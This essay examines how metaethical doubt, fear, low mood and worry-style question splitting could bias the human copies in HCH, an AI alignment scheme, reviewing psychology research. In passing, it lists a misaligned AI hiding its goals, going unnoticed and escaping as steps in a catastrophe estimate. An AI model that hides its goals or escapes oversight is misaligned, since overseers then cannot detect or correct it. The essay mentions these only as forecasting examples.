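Weakening people's belief in free will probably doesn't make them cheat more. The first experiment on this failed to replicate in a large project on the reproducibility of psychology, according to *Communicating the Neuroscience of Psychopathy and Its Influence on Moral Behavior*. Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) made five more attempts, with 2,499 people in total, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* They struggled to shift belief in free will reliably and found little evidence that it was linked to cheating.

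In *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Their coauthor Schooler had helped start this line of research. Arguments against free will lowered people's belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got these arguments ended up more skeptical than about 61% of the comparison group. But the researchers found no evidence that this changed anything else, such as cheating or how harshly people punish others.

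A shift this small probably wouldn't change behavior much, even if the belief mattered. Suppose that people whose belief in free will is one standard deviation weaker cheat 0.3 standard deviations more (an invented figure). The arguments would then increase cheating by about 0.09 standard deviations, and a single experiment would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Vohs and Schooler's first experiment had 30 people. The early results were therefore most likely flukes, but the later ones don't show what happens to somebody who becomes thoroughly convinced.

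### A prompt isn't a conversion

A copy of Hugh who spends a day on the foundations of morality may reach a conclusion that he has tested and believes. A stranger's question on the way to the subway, by contrast, brings one thought to mind and leaves people's other views unchanged. Genschow and colleagues' results suggest that even in the free-will experiments, the change in belief may fade within a single session. It averaged 0.38 standard deviations when researchers measured it immediately and 0.21 when people did another task first, though the two figures come from different experiments.

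A considered change of view could weaken motivation more than a prompt does, because it lasts and spreads to other beliefs. It could also weaken it less, because the person has time to find other reasons for what they already care about. Someone who loses their faith may wonder for a month why they should be honest, and then notice that they still hate lying to their friends.

Better evidence comes from people who have held a view for years. Crone and Levy (2019), in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, ran four studies and concluded that people who believe in free will don't behave better. Their measures could detect some differences in behavior, because people who considered being moral central to who they are tended to give more and cheat less. On moral realism itself, Young and Durwin mention observations by the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Rust, which some take to suggest that ethicists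 behave much the same whether or not they are moral realists. But ethicists chose to spend their careers on morality, and any who lost interest in it after becoming anti-realists may have left the field.

Some of Durwin's passers-by signed up for monthly donations that they could cancel at any time. This could have provided a longer test, but the researchers had no way to follow up. A charity could ask its monthly donors about moral realism every year and see whether those who stop believing in it also stop giving.

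### Would anything still matter?

Philosophers disagree about whether anti-realism should change what we care about. Derek Parfit, who defended a form of moral realism in *On What Matters* (2011), thought that nothing would matter if there were no truths about reasons beyond the facts that science describes. In his view, something matters only if we have reason to care about it, and such reasons can't just be facts about what we happen to want.

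Parfit's strongest premise is that wanting something doesn't by itself make it worth wanting. A man who wants to count blades of grass all day has a desire, but it's fair to ask whether he has any reason to do it. If the only reasons anyone can give are other desires, then caring about a child's pain seems to have no better support than counting grass.

R. M. Hare objected to this way of thinking in his 1957 essay *Nothing Matters*. He describes a Swiss student who was staying with Hare's family in Oxford and became convinced, after reading a novel by Camus, that nothing mattered. Hare asked him what people use the word "matters" for, and they agreed that it expresses concern. Hare then asked whose concern the student was denying, and the student admitted that he himself cared about many things.

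Hare's story is encouraging, but it is a single anecdote, told by Hare himself about an argument he won. Parfit thought Hare had missed the point, since the student could care about many things and still wonder whether any of them were worth caring about. Hare could reply that this question makes sense only to someone who already accepts Parfit's idea of a reason.

In *If Nothing Matters* (2017), Guy Kahane says that believing in nihilism could be disastrous, because people who really believed that nothing matters would stop thinking of particular things as good or bad, and would then stop caring about them. But he argues that it makes no sense to fear that nihilism is true, because if nothing matters, it can't be bad that nothing matters.

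Believing that nothing is objectively right or wrong could plausibly weaken motivation, because concern often follows judgment. A lawyer who decides that a partnership isn't worth having may stop wanting it within weeks. But parents don't love their children because they have concluded that the children are valuable, and many smokers think cigarettes are worthless and still want one. Beliefs from philosophy may also be unusually weak. Hume wrote that his skepticism faded when he had dinner and played backgammon with friends. A copy of Hugh who works alone for a day has no such company, so his skepticism might last longer.

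Together, Parfit and Kahane describe how an anti-realist, who believes there are no objective reasons, could lose all motivation. She accepts that nothing matters without objective reasons, concludes that nothing matters, and stops caring. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that many people would never accept that nothing matters without objective reasons.

Carlsmith imagines a robot that wants only to follow a ranking of possible worlds, written on a piece of paper in an envelope under Mount Everest. The robot then learns that there is almost certainly no envelope. It can't simply do what it likes instead, because it only knows how to ask what the envelope would recommend. It may break down, or it may plan only for the unlikely case in which the envelope exists and spend its life looking for money to search for platinum chests in hidden dimensions.

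Carlsmith doubts that he is like this robot, though some philosophers treat themselves as if they were. He imagines learning for certain that there are no moral facts beyond the natural world, and then finding a deer caught in barbed wire. The deer is in pain and wants to get free, and he wants to free it. He cuts his hands doing so, and the lack of moral facts never seems relevant. The strongest support for his view is that most readers will probably expect to react the same way.

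However, people don't always accurately predict how they would react to a belief they don't hold. Carlsmith admits that his reaction is fallible evidence, that other people may differ, and that this is a question of psychology. A deer in front of you is also more moving than 10^30 people who may never exist. Someone who would free the deer without thinking might still need a belief in objective value to care about the far future.

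Believing in objective moral facts doesn't guarantee motivation either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), people's moral judgments typically motivate them at least to some degree. But Carlsmith imagines a world in which the moral facts require everyone to produce as much helium as possible. People could know this and not care, and although some would make helium out of duty, they would probably do it badly.

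### Whether to keep saying "wrong"

Suppose Hugh becomes an error theorist, meaning he thinks that moral statements are attempts to describe objective facts and that all of them fail. He still has to decide how to write his answers. The philosophers Richard Garner and Richard Joyce, who disagree about this problem, edited a collection on it, *The End of Morality* (2019).

Garner wants people to give up moral language, and his best argument is that it makes conflicts worse. Two neighbors who want different things can compromise, but if each believes the other is wicked, doing so feels like a betrayal. The obvious objection is that moral language also restrains people, and nobody knows what would replace it. There is also little evidence for the supposed harm. Young and Durwin mention pilot results that did not support the idea that moral realism makes people more punitive.

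Joyce thinks an error theorist could treat morality as a useful fiction. People who believe that stealing isn't objectively wrong can still tell themselves that it is, which may stop them when they feel tempted. This relies on the plausible premise that thinking "that's wrong" restrains people more than thinking "I'd regret that in the long run". But the fiction may not restrain someone when the temptation is strong, because the person can always remember that it's a fiction.

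If a copy in HCH follows Joyce's advice and writes "it would be wrong to let humanity die out" as part of a useful fiction, the copy above it will probably take the sentence as a sincere report, and may give it far more confidence than its writer would. Garner's advice is safer here because everyone in the tree can tell what "I would hate this, and I think most people would" means, though it is a weaker claim.

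### If Hugh decides that nothing is right

Suppose Hugh has a day to work out what is right for the far future, and by noon he is 90% sure that nothing is right or wrong. If Kahane's prediction applies to him, he loses interest, writes "the question has no answer" and does no more work on it that afternoon. He needn't be unhappy. Tolstoy suffered terribly when he thought life was pointless, but another person might find the same thought restful and deliberate just as poorly.

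Nobody seems to have measured this loss of effort directly. Researchers could ask one group of volunteers to spend a day studying the best arguments against moral facts and another to spend it studying an unrelated topic. Both groups would then check a long policy report with 20 planted contradictions. If the first group found fewer of them or gave up sooner, the worry would have some basis. The researchers should also record what people believed at the end, since some of the first group will remain unconvinced.

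Hugh might instead keep working for the sake of the 10% chance that something matters, since he loses nothing by trying if nothing does. Carlsmith has met philosophers who reason like this. The reasoning keeps them working, but it has a technical flaw. Nihilism gives actions no value at all, rather than a value of zero, so there is no number to multiply by 90%. William MacAskill calls this the infectiousness of nihilism, because even a small chance of it seems to spoil the whole calculation. Leaving nihilism out of the calculation avoids the problem, but doing so needs a justification.

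The policy could also distort Hugh's estimates, much as Rodriguez's focus on the futures she can influence could distort hers. He has also treated nihilism as the only alternative to moral facts, and so ignored the possibility that the future matters because people care about it.

A third possibility is that Hugh answers a different question. Because he can't say what is objectively right, he works out what people would want if they were well informed and had thought it over. This may be an excellent answer if he says what he has done. If he doesn't, the copy above him will mistake a forecast of human preferences for a conclusion about morality. She may then combine it with an answer from a copy who is still a realist, even though the two copies answered different questions.

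Hugh may also just carry on as before. Someone who wants people in the future to have good lives can compare plans for achieving that without deciding whether anything is objectively good. If Carlsmith is right about most people, carrying on is the most likely outcome. The existing evidence roughly suggests the same, although it mostly concerns free will and small donations.

The designers could make it more likely by asking what Hugh would endorse after careful reflection, which is closer to what Christiano wanted from HCH. An anti-realist can answer that question without pretending. But if there are moral facts, and careful reflection by someone like Hugh doesn't lead to them, the designers will get a confident answer about what Hugh would endorse when they needed to know what is right.

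## Do anxiety and low mood distort estimates of catastrophe?

If Hugh carries on, many of his copies will have to estimate how likely some disaster is, and some of them may be frightened when they do. Psychologists have spent four decades testing whether mood affects estimates like these. Their results suggest that fear raises them, though usually not by much.

### A sad story in the newspaper

Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published the best-known experiments on this question in 1983. People who had read a short newspaper-style report of somebody's death gave higher estimates of how often various things kill people than those who hadn't. Estimates rose about as much for causes of death unrelated to the story as for similar ones. Johnson and Tversky had expected a story about a fatal fire, for example, to mainly raise estimates for fires. A happy story lowered estimates by a comparable amount.

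The even rise in estimates suggests that people judge risk partly by their mood, taking their own bad feeling as a sign that the world is dangerous. If the story had worked by bringing examples to mind, one about a fire should have raised estimates for fires most. If mood works this way, a copy of Hugh who has just read a moving account of one death might overestimate the danger from asteroids. In 2000, however, David DeSteno and colleagues found a more specific effect, in which sad people gave higher estimates for sad events and angry people for infuriating ones.

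In 1983, Gillian Butler and Andrew Mathews asked anxious patients, depressed patients and people with neither problem how likely various events were. The anxious patients thought unpleasant events were more likely to happen to them and would be worse if they did. In 1987, Butler and Mathews studied students waiting to take an important exam, and again anxiety went with higher estimates of how likely bad events were. These estimates mostly concerned the person's own future. Extinction would happen to everyone, including the person answering, so it isn't obvious how far the finding applies to it.

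An anxious patient who expects to lose her job may also be right, because anxiety can make it harder to keep one.

The best summary of this research is a 2020 meta-analysis by Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, which pooled 68 samples with 9,544 people and covered both risk estimates and risky choices. More fearful people gave higher estimates and took fewer risks, with an average correlation of .22, so fear accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. At that correlation, if forecasters' estimates of some catastrophe had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, someone whose fear was one standard deviation above average would give an estimate about 3 points above average.

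People's estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone run from under 1% to over 90%, and an effect this small can't explain much of that spread. But the results varied a lot between studies, and most didn't involve people who were panicking about the end of the world, so the effect could be bigger in a very frightened person.

### Fear and anger

Unpleasant emotions may differ in how they affect estimates of risk. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices. In this respect, angry people resembled happy people more than fearful ones. The pattern appeared both with emotions people already had and with emotions the researchers induced.

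Their explanation is that each emotion comes with a view of the situation, which people then carry over to other questions. A frightened person feels uncertain and not in control, while an angry person feels sure of what happened and able to do something about it. If that's right, someone who is furious with AI companies may estimate a lower chance of catastrophe than someone who is just as upset but frightened. Designers who monitored only whether a copy of Hugh was in a bad mood would miss this difference.

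Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of the original experiments with 780 Americans online. These experiments measured how fearful or angry people usually are. The predicted pattern appeared for general optimism, positive events and ambiguous events, but not for negative events.

The lack of an effect for negative events is awkward here, since catastrophes are extremely negative. Perhaps fearful people expect fewer good things without expecting more disasters. This would still matter in a probability tree, because a fearful copy might give a normal estimate of how likely AI is to become dangerous but a low estimate of how likely anyone is to find a way to make it safe.

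The replication also found no support for the claim about risky choices. The original researchers used a well-known problem in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 for sure, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In a letter to their reviewers, *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #772*, the replicators suggest that COVID-19 may have changed how people think about such a problem. This is plausible, but such explanations are easy to come up with once the results are known.

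They also tested the theory on hope. Hopeful people feel good, but they are uncertain and not fully in control, so the theory makes specific predictions about their estimates. The results didn't support those predictions. Chambers (2024) calls the evidence mixed in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, which accompanies the peer reviews. One reviewer, Maximilian Primbs, thought the replication was partially successful. He also complained that the draft focused too much on whether effects were statistically significant and not enough on whether they were large enough to matter.

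The replication measured emotions without inducing them, so it can't show that fear causes pessimism. Pessimism may instead cause fear, since people who expect good things to pass them by have reason to be afraid. A 2003 study by Lerner and three colleagues gives better evidence of causation. Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, they surveyed 973 Americans and prompted some to dwell on what frightened them about terrorism and others on what angered them. The frightened group gave higher estimates of risk than the angry group. In this study the emotion was about the danger itself, as it would be for a copy thinking about extinction, whereas in Johnson and Tversky's experiments the emotion came from an irrelevant story.

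### Are depressed people more realistic?

So far, a bad mood has seemed to impair judgment, but a popular theory that psychologists call depressive realism holds that mildly depressed people see the world more accurately and that everybody else is too cheerful. If it is true, designers who replace a gloomy Hugh with a contented one will get worse answers.

The theory comes from experiments by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson in 1979. Students could press a button or leave it alone, and then a green light either came on or didn't. After many rounds, they estimated how much control they had over the light. Their actual control was the chance of the light coming on when they pressed minus the chance when they didn't. If the light came on 75% of the time either way, they had no control.

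In Alloy and Abramson's experiments, students who weren't depressed tended to think they had some control over the light when they had none, if it came on often or earned them money. Depressed students judged this more accurately. They also did about as well as the others when there was real control to detect. Pessimism alone therefore doesn't explain the results, because a person who always answered "none" would have been accurate only when there was no control.

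Depressive realism, the effect in which depressed people judge more accurately than others, shrank as more studies came in. A 2012 meta-analysis by Moore and Fresco combined 75 studies with 7,305 people and found a difference of just 0.07 standard deviations in favor of depressed people. On average, both depressed and non-depressed people were too optimistic, but depressed people were somewhat less so.

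Dev and colleagues (2022) later tested this again in a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students. People did a version of the button task and also rated their own performance on a test. Depressive symptoms were unrelated to overconfidence and didn't make people less likely to overestimate their control. In the online group, people with more symptoms overestimated their control more, the reverse of the classic finding.

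This gives little reason to think that sadness improves people's judgment, or that it harms their judgment on the task with lights and buttons. That task is very different from forecasting, but it bears on how much people's efforts can change what happens with AI, a question that copies of Hugh would often face. If a copy in low spirits says that nothing can be done, its mood is no reason to believe it more.

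### When a higher estimate is a better one

Suppose fear raises Hugh's estimate from 10% to 13%. We can call this a distortion only if we know that 10% was closer to the truth, and calm people's estimates can be badly wrong.

In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various things cause death, the same kind of question Johnson and Tversky used. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated certain causes for reasons such as exposure and memorability.

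A low mood that raises every estimate of risk can make some estimates more accurate and others less. Suppose one cause kills 100 people a year and another kills 100,000, and a person who is calm estimates 200 and 50,000. If a sad story then raises both estimates by half, the first moves further from the truth, to 300, and the second moves closer, to 75,000. Nobody knows the true risk of extinction, so we can't tell whether a low mood makes estimates of it better or worse. A little fear might improve the judgment of someone who dismisses every unprecedented disaster as science fiction.

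The 2003 terrorism study is unusual because the outcome is known. On average, people put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within the next year at about 20%. That rate would have meant nearly 60 million injuries nationwide, far more than occurred. So the extra fear did make people less accurate. But the angry group's estimates were also far too high, and lowering everyone's estimates to that group's level would have removed only a small part of the error.

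With enough outcomes, we can check whether a calm or an anxious forecaster is better calibrated. Suppose each judges 100 possible disasters, and the calm one gives every disaster a 10% chance while the anxious one gives each 20%. The anxious forecaster was better calibrated if 19 of the disasters happen, and the calm one was if only 9 do.

Extinction offers no such record, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Humanity could survive the century whether the right estimate in 2026 was 1% or 40%. At most, engineers could test Hugh on questions with known or soon-to-be-known answers, on good days and bad days, and see whether his estimates shift and in which direction. If he reliably says 55% on bad days for things that happen half the time, they could correct for it. They would still have to assume that fear affects his estimates of extinction in the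 same way.

### Five small exaggerations

A small shift of 5 percentage points can matter more in a probability tree, where a copy may have to multiply several such answers together.

Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps: someone builds a very powerful AI, it has the wrong goals, nobody notices, it escapes, and nobody manages to stop it. A copy of Hugh gives each step to a separate assistant, who estimates its chance assuming the previous steps have happened. If each estimate is 0.50, the chance of catastrophe is 0.50 multiplied by itself five times, or 3.1%. If a little fear raises each estimate to 0.55, the result is 5.0%, about 1.6 times as much.

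| Estimate for each step | Chance that all five happen | Compared with 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.8% | 0.6 times |
| 0.50 | 3.1% | the same |
| 0.55 | 5.0% | 1.6 times |
| 0.60 | 7.8% | 2.5 times |

No single answer in the third row looks wrong, and the exaggeration shows up only when the answers are multiplied together. If the copy at the top asked an assistant to defend 0.55, it would probably get a sensible defense, and so would a copy who asked about 0.50.

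Asking many copies about each step and averaging their answers reduces random error, but not a bias they all share. If individual answers scatter around the correct value of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the errors are independent, the average of 100 answers will usually be within about 0.02 of 0.50. But if fear of the subject raises every copy's answer by 0.05, the average of 100 answers will be close to 0.55, and the average of 10,000 will be even closer, so adding copies makes the wrong number look more certain. Averaging over different people would help only if some were less frightened than others, and the members of a team recruited for its concern about AI might well all be equally frightened.

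The size of the problem also depends on how the question is framed. If humanity instead survives only when five things all go right, each with a chance of 0.50, the chance of catastrophe is 96.9%. If fear lowers each estimate to 0.45, the chance rises to 98.2%, a difference that would hardly change anyone's plans. Small biases do the most damage when a disaster requires many things to go wrong, because they then multiply a low probability that someone may weigh against an enormous loss.

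### Is fear behind the forecasts?

People on LessWrong have argued for years about whether something like this has already happened to the AI safety community. The best-known advocate of the idea that it has is Valentine, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012. He says he realized in 2020 that he had been using the fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

His mid-2025 post *Consider chilling out in 2028* begins with his parents, who had heard warnings of unbreathable air by the 1970s, then of population collapse, then of the year-2000 computer bug and the Mayan calendar. His father thought that people who can't face their own death project that fear onto the world and turn reasonable concerns into predictions of the end of everything.

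Valentine suggests that many very smart people carry a pain from before they could speak, and that it affects how they see the whole world. Describing how doomed everyone is becomes a way of crying for help. Other people agree that it is terrifying, which feels a bit like being heard but doesn't comfort anyone, so the descriptions get more dire. He isn't attached to the details and isn't sure that any of this is happening. He thinks the danger from AI is real, but claims that frightened people may choose what to say about it for its effect rather than its truth.

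He is right that people can have a distorted picture of a real danger. His claim about infancy is much weaker, because he has no evidence that people in the field had more painful infancies than, say, optimistic software engineers. He concedes that his view would be hard to disprove if it were wrong, and that someone confident about AI risk could reasonably ignore him.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *the other side of the tidal wave* worried about the alignment community becoming "temperamentally pessimistic" in a way that colors its judgments. That could happen in any group whose members spend years discussing the same threat.

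In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine writes that he would like people to pause and ask whether emotion is driving their predictions if January 2028 feels basically like 2025 and they are still saying that disaster is just around the corner. Several commenters thought this was a bad test. One pointed out that most people he knows with fairly short timelines expect the critical period in about 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would be little evidence against their forecasts. Another noted that slow progress would be evidence about when superhuman AI will arrive, but hardly any about how dangerous it will be.

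Valentine answered that they were describing what would change their minds about timelines, but he wanted to know what people should expect to see if distress explains the focus on doom. It's a fair question, and nobody gave a very good answer.

Probability theory offers one possible test. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way their own estimate will move. If you say 10% today but feel sure that the next impressive AI will scare you into saying 20%, you already have the information you need to say 20%. If a forecaster's estimates keep climbing in response to news they had expected, that would suggest something other than evidence is moving them. One person's record wouldn't show much, because real surprises can also come several in a row. Records from a few hundred people who wrote down their expectations beforehand would be more useful.

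For at least one person in the discussion, fear seems to have risen and fallen with his reading of the evidence. In the mid-2000s he expected superhuman AI between 2035 and 2045. By about 2018 he had moved away from that prediction because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet. Then GPT-3, an early large language model, made him nervous again, and after a later version he returned to his original dates.

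### What spreads

Even if every forecaster is calm, the forecasts people hear about could be too alarming. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI rapidly overtakes people, had a polished website, a famous coauthor and a YouTube video. Someone who saw it on social media could easily conclude that everyone in AI safety expects disaster in 2027, even though its authors' median estimates, given in a footnote on the front page, were somewhat later.

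One commenter defended the emphasis on short timelines because governments have to act now if AI does arrive very soon. Another replied that alarming forecasts spread because they are exciting, not because of that strategic concern, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if excitement produced exactly as much attention as good strategy requires. The reply seems right, and it explains more simply than Valentine does why a forum's mood might be gloomier than its members' considered views.

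HCH has some protection against this because a copy reads all ten of the answers it asked for, so a frightening one can't crowd out the others by spreading more widely. It may still make a stronger impression. Valentine thinks most people treat a 10% chance of something terrible as either nothing or a certainty. A copy could accurately report a 10% chance of disaster, and the copy above it could still plan as though the disaster were certain.

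### Or do the forecasts cause the fear?

People who believe they will probably die in the next ten years have good reason to be afraid. If anxious people in AI safety turned out to give higher estimates of catastrophe than calm ones, the first explanation to consider would be that their estimates made them anxious.

An *AI 2027* co-author said in the discussion that he really had thought the timeline was that short. His estimate had moved about a year later over the previous year, and he said it had been very nice, psychologically, to have timelines lengthening again, which they had not been from 2020 to 2024. In his account, the estimate changed first and his mood followed. This is only one account, and a person whose mood improves for some other reason might also start to find reassuring arguments more convincing. But we would expect to hear accounts like his if forecasts cause the fear.

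Others reported little connection either way. One person, who has worked hard on such projects since about 2015, said his periods of depression and burnout had much more to do with his workplace and his own psychological mistakes than with timelines. Jessica Taylor's memories of MIRI also suggest a looser link, since she was terrified of an assassination that she would have bet against.

A higher estimate of catastrophe can cause fear while fear also raises the estimate. A person reads a persuasive argument, raises his estimate from 5% to 15%, and becomes frightened. The fear then adds a percentage point or two, which frightens him slightly more. If each round adds less than the one before, as it would with an effect of the size found in the 2020 meta-analysis, his estimate settles close to 15%.

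Mood can influence a forecast of extinction because the arguments leave a wide range open at many steps, and the forecaster has to pick a number by feel. Two people can agree on every argument about whether an AI would hide its goals, yet one says 30% and the other says 50%. Some critics object that the forecaster's mood is irrelevant because an argument is sound or unsound whoever makes it. That is true of a proof, but the arguments in a forecast of extinction don't settle the number.

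The people in these discussions mostly argued from introspection and observations of their friends. Nobody cited a study comparing forecasters' moods with their estimates of the chance of extinction. Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could ask a few hundred forecasters every week for their mood and their estimates, and see which tends to change first. To test whether mood affects the estimates, they could have a random half read a sad story unrelated to AI just before answering.

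Studies should also include questions that will be settled within months, such as whether an AI will reach a given score on a test by spring. Anxious forecasters may expect faster progress than calm ones, and researchers would soon know who was right.

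## Does splitting a worry into smaller questions calm it or feed it?

A forecaster can break a question into smaller ones instead of picking a number by feel, and HCH depends on Hugh doing this with any question he can't answer directly. Psychologists who study worry have an experiment that also turns one question into many, and people who worry a lot tend to finish it more uncomfortable than they started.

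### The same question, over and over

In the catastrophizing interview, a psychologist asks a person what worries them about their main worry, then asks what would be frightening or bad about each answer if it happened. This continues until the person can't think of another answer, and the score is the number of answers, or steps.

A hypothetical student who worries about failing an exam might go from that worry to the fear of a wasted life in seven steps, none of them absurd on its own. If she failed, she would have to repeat the year. Her friends would then graduate without her, she would be lonely, and she would stop studying. She would never get a degree or find work she liked, and in old age she would feel that she had wasted her life.

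Vasey and Borkovec (1992), in *A catastrophizing assessment of worrisome thoughts*, compared how chronic worriers and other people thought through two worries each. The worriers produced more steps, and their discomfort rose as they went on, while the others' didn't change. Both groups imagined mostly the same sorts of events, but the worriers thought theirs were more likely to happen.

The student's sequence shows how easily someone could overestimate the chance of the last step. If each step has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that failing the exam leads to a wasted life by this route is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. If she has a 10% chance of failing, the whole sequence has about a 2% chance. The psychologist doesn't ask her to work this out, and she may remember only that every step seemed likely. In HCH, the copy of Hugh who asked the sub-questions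 has to combine the answers, so he has an obvious point at which to multiply the probabilities.

The psychologist also asks only what would be bad, never what might prevent it or how the student would cope. Vasey and Borkovec modeled the interview on decatastrophizing, a technique in which therapists take patients through a feared sequence to make it less frightening. *The development and psychometric properties of a self-report Catastrophizing Questionnaire*, however, calls the interview essentially the opposite of that technique. Follow-up questions can therefore calm a worry or feed it, depending on what they ask about.

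The same paper points out that the interviewer knows who the worriers are, and that people may keep inventing steps because they think the interviewer wants more. A talkative person could also get a high score without being especially worried.

Vasey and Borkovec thought that worriers had asked themselves "what if?" so often that they had a store of answers ready. That may be part of the explanation, but *The Perseverative Worry Bout* (Davey and Meeten, 2016) cites a 1998 study by Davey and Levy in which worriers also produced long sequences about hypothetical problems they wouldn't have considered before. A question about infinite value could therefore start a worrier on a long sequence even if he had never thought about it.

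### When does a worrier stop?

People in a bad mood don't seem to produce more steps just because the mood brings bad things to mind. In *Mood-as-input and catastrophic worrying* (2001), Startup and Davey tested this explanation by putting healthy volunteers in a bad, good or neutral mood. Those in a bad mood gave more answers whether they had to say what was bad about a situation or what was good about it. If the mood only made bad thoughts easier to find, it shouldn't have lengthened a list of good things.

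Their alternative, the mood-as-input hypothesis, is that people use their mood to judge whether to stop, and that the mood's effect depends on the question they are trying to answer. The hypothesis would also explain the results of MacDonald and Davey's text-checking experiment.

| Mood | "Have I done all I can?" | "Do I feel like continuing?" |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | It feels unfinished, so they carry on | They aren't enjoying it, so they stop |
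| Good | It feels finished, so they stop | They are enjoying it, so they carry on |

Psychologists call these questions stop rules. *Goal Directed Worry Rules Are Associated with Distinct Patterns* describes the questionnaire that measures them, which includes statements such as "I must keep worrying about this, otherwise things won't get done properly". People who agree with that statement have a strict stop rule, the kind in the middle column. Chronic worriers are especially likely to use one.

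Startup and Davey then told worriers and nonworriers which stopping rule to use in the catastrophizing interview. Worriers produced significantly more steps than nonworriers when told to continue for as long as they could think of anything, but slightly fewer when told to continue only while they felt like it. How long chronic worriers go on therefore depends partly on the instruction, which designers can change more easily than temperament, and not only on a habit of persisting.

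Other experiments support the idea. In *Mood as input and perseverative worrying*, Meeten and Davey found the predicted pattern whichever unpleasant mood they induced. In *Mood-as-input and depressive rumination*, people in a bad mood who used the strict rule ruminated longest. But Meeten and Davey's review, *Mood-as-input hypothesis and perseverative psychopathologies*, draws on laboratory studies that imitate clinical problems. Davey is also an author of much of this research, so tests by other groups would help.

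The order of cause and effect isn't certain either. In *An experimental investigation of the effect of negative mood*, Britton (2021) tested whether a bad mood leads to strict rules, which then lead to compulsive checking. The data fitted that account, but they also fitted one in which the checking leads to the strict rules.

If mood-as-input is right, a copy of Hugh considering a question about extinction is prone to rely on his mood. According to Davey and Meeten, people do this when they lack expertise, when the task is complex, and when their mood seems relevant to it. Nobody is an expert on human extinction, the question is very complex, and Hugh could easily think that his dread is relevant.

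A sense of responsibility may make Hugh stricter. In *Inflated responsibility and the use of stop rules for catastrophic worrying*, Startup and Davey found that high worriers started the task feeling more responsible for considering every issue. Davey and Meeten also report that people continue longer when experimenters make them feel responsible for bad outcomes. Designers who explain to Hugh why his answer matters should help him stay on the question, but they could also convince him that he must leave nothing out.

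Trying to leave nothing out quickly increases the number of copies in a tree. If every copy asks 12 sub-questions instead of 10, a tree with four levels below the top has 1 + 12 + 144 + 1,728 + 20,736 = 22,621 copies, about twice as many as before. Designers could cap the number of sub-questions at ten, but a worried copy might then spend the day deciding which ten to ask.

It would also be a mistake to tell Hugh to continue only while he feels like it, because he would give up early on the most upsetting questions. He needs a rule that doesn't depend on his mood, such as stopping once three sub-questions in a row have moved his estimate by less than a percentage point. He could still stop too early if all three were badly chosen, but the copy above him could see which questions he had asked.

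### Asking why and asking how

The content of the questions may matter as well as their number. The psychologist Edward Watkins distinguishes abstract from concrete thinking about one's problems. After a bad job interview, someone thinking abstractly asks why it happened and what it means ("Why do I always fail?"), while someone thinking concretely asks how it happened ("Which question threw me, and what did I say next?"). *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences* describes abstract thinking as focused on causes and consequences, and concrete thinking as focused on specific details and more likely to lead to a solution.

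Brooding is mostly abstract in this sense, but Watkins's idea applies to worry too. *Assessing Repetitive Negative Thinking Using Categorical and Transdiagnostic Approaches* explains that, on this theory, the effects of repetitive thinking depend on how people think and whether that way of thinking suits the situation, rather than on what they think about. If so, thinking about death all day needn't hurt Hugh, provided he asks the right kind of question about it.

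In a 2005 experiment, Watkins and Michelle Moulds had depressed patients focus on themselves either abstractly or concretely. The concrete group became better at working out how to solve social problems. In 2008, Watkins, Moberly and Moulds found that people who had practiced abstract thinking were more upset by a failure than those who had practiced concrete thinking. The 2005 result is more useful here because it concerns the quality of people's solutions, not just how they felt.

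Watkins also tried teaching people to think concretely. Watkins and Moberly (2009), in *Concreteness training reduces dysphoria*, recruited people who had shown symptoms of depression two weeks in a row. They randomly assigned some to relaxation training and the others to relaxation training plus exercises in thinking specifically about emotional events. Everyone had one session, then used recordings every day for a week. Depressive symptoms fell more in the group with the extra exercises, but the difference in rumination was only marginally significant. That group also had more to do and may have expected more benefit from the training.

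In a larger trial that Watkins and colleagues published in 2012, patients with major depression improved more with concreteness training than with usual care alone, but no more than patients who got relaxation training. Concreteness training did reduce rumination more than relaxation training did. So people can probably learn to ruminate less this way, but relaxation training may help their mood just as much.

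*Why is rumination unhelpful in adolescents?* reports two experiments that compared abstract and concrete thinking, but neither had a group that did nothing, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference arose because abstract thinking hurt and how much because concrete thinking helped. *Concrete vs. Abstract Processing in Repetitive Negative Thinking* found that concrete thinking softened people's emotional reactions but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, made it harder for them to shift their attention. A copy of Hugh who thinks concretely may be calmer but slower to move on.

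### Three ways to split one question

Suppose a copy gets the question "Is human extinction likely?" It could split the question in at least three ways.

| Way of splitting | Typical sub-questions | A question further down | When a copy can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| By causes of dread | What would be the worst thing about it? What would the last people go through? | What would be the worst thing about being the last person alive? | Hard to say, since something else is always bad |
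| By abstract reasons | Why would a species destroy itself? Why do people ignore warnings? | Why are people shortsighted? | When an explanation seems deep enough |
| By checkable events | How often do huge asteroids hit the Earth? How deadly was the worst pandemic on record? | How many huge asteroids have astronomers found near the Earth's orbit? | When it has found the figure or learned that nobody has one |

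Splitting a worry by dread works like the catastrophizing interview, except that the questions branch into a tree. It would probably be unpleasant, but the bigger problem is that none of the sub-questions is about probability. Even if Hugh were perfectly cheerful, the copy of him at the top could receive ten moving descriptions of the end of humanity and have no better reason to put its probability at 1% than at 40%.

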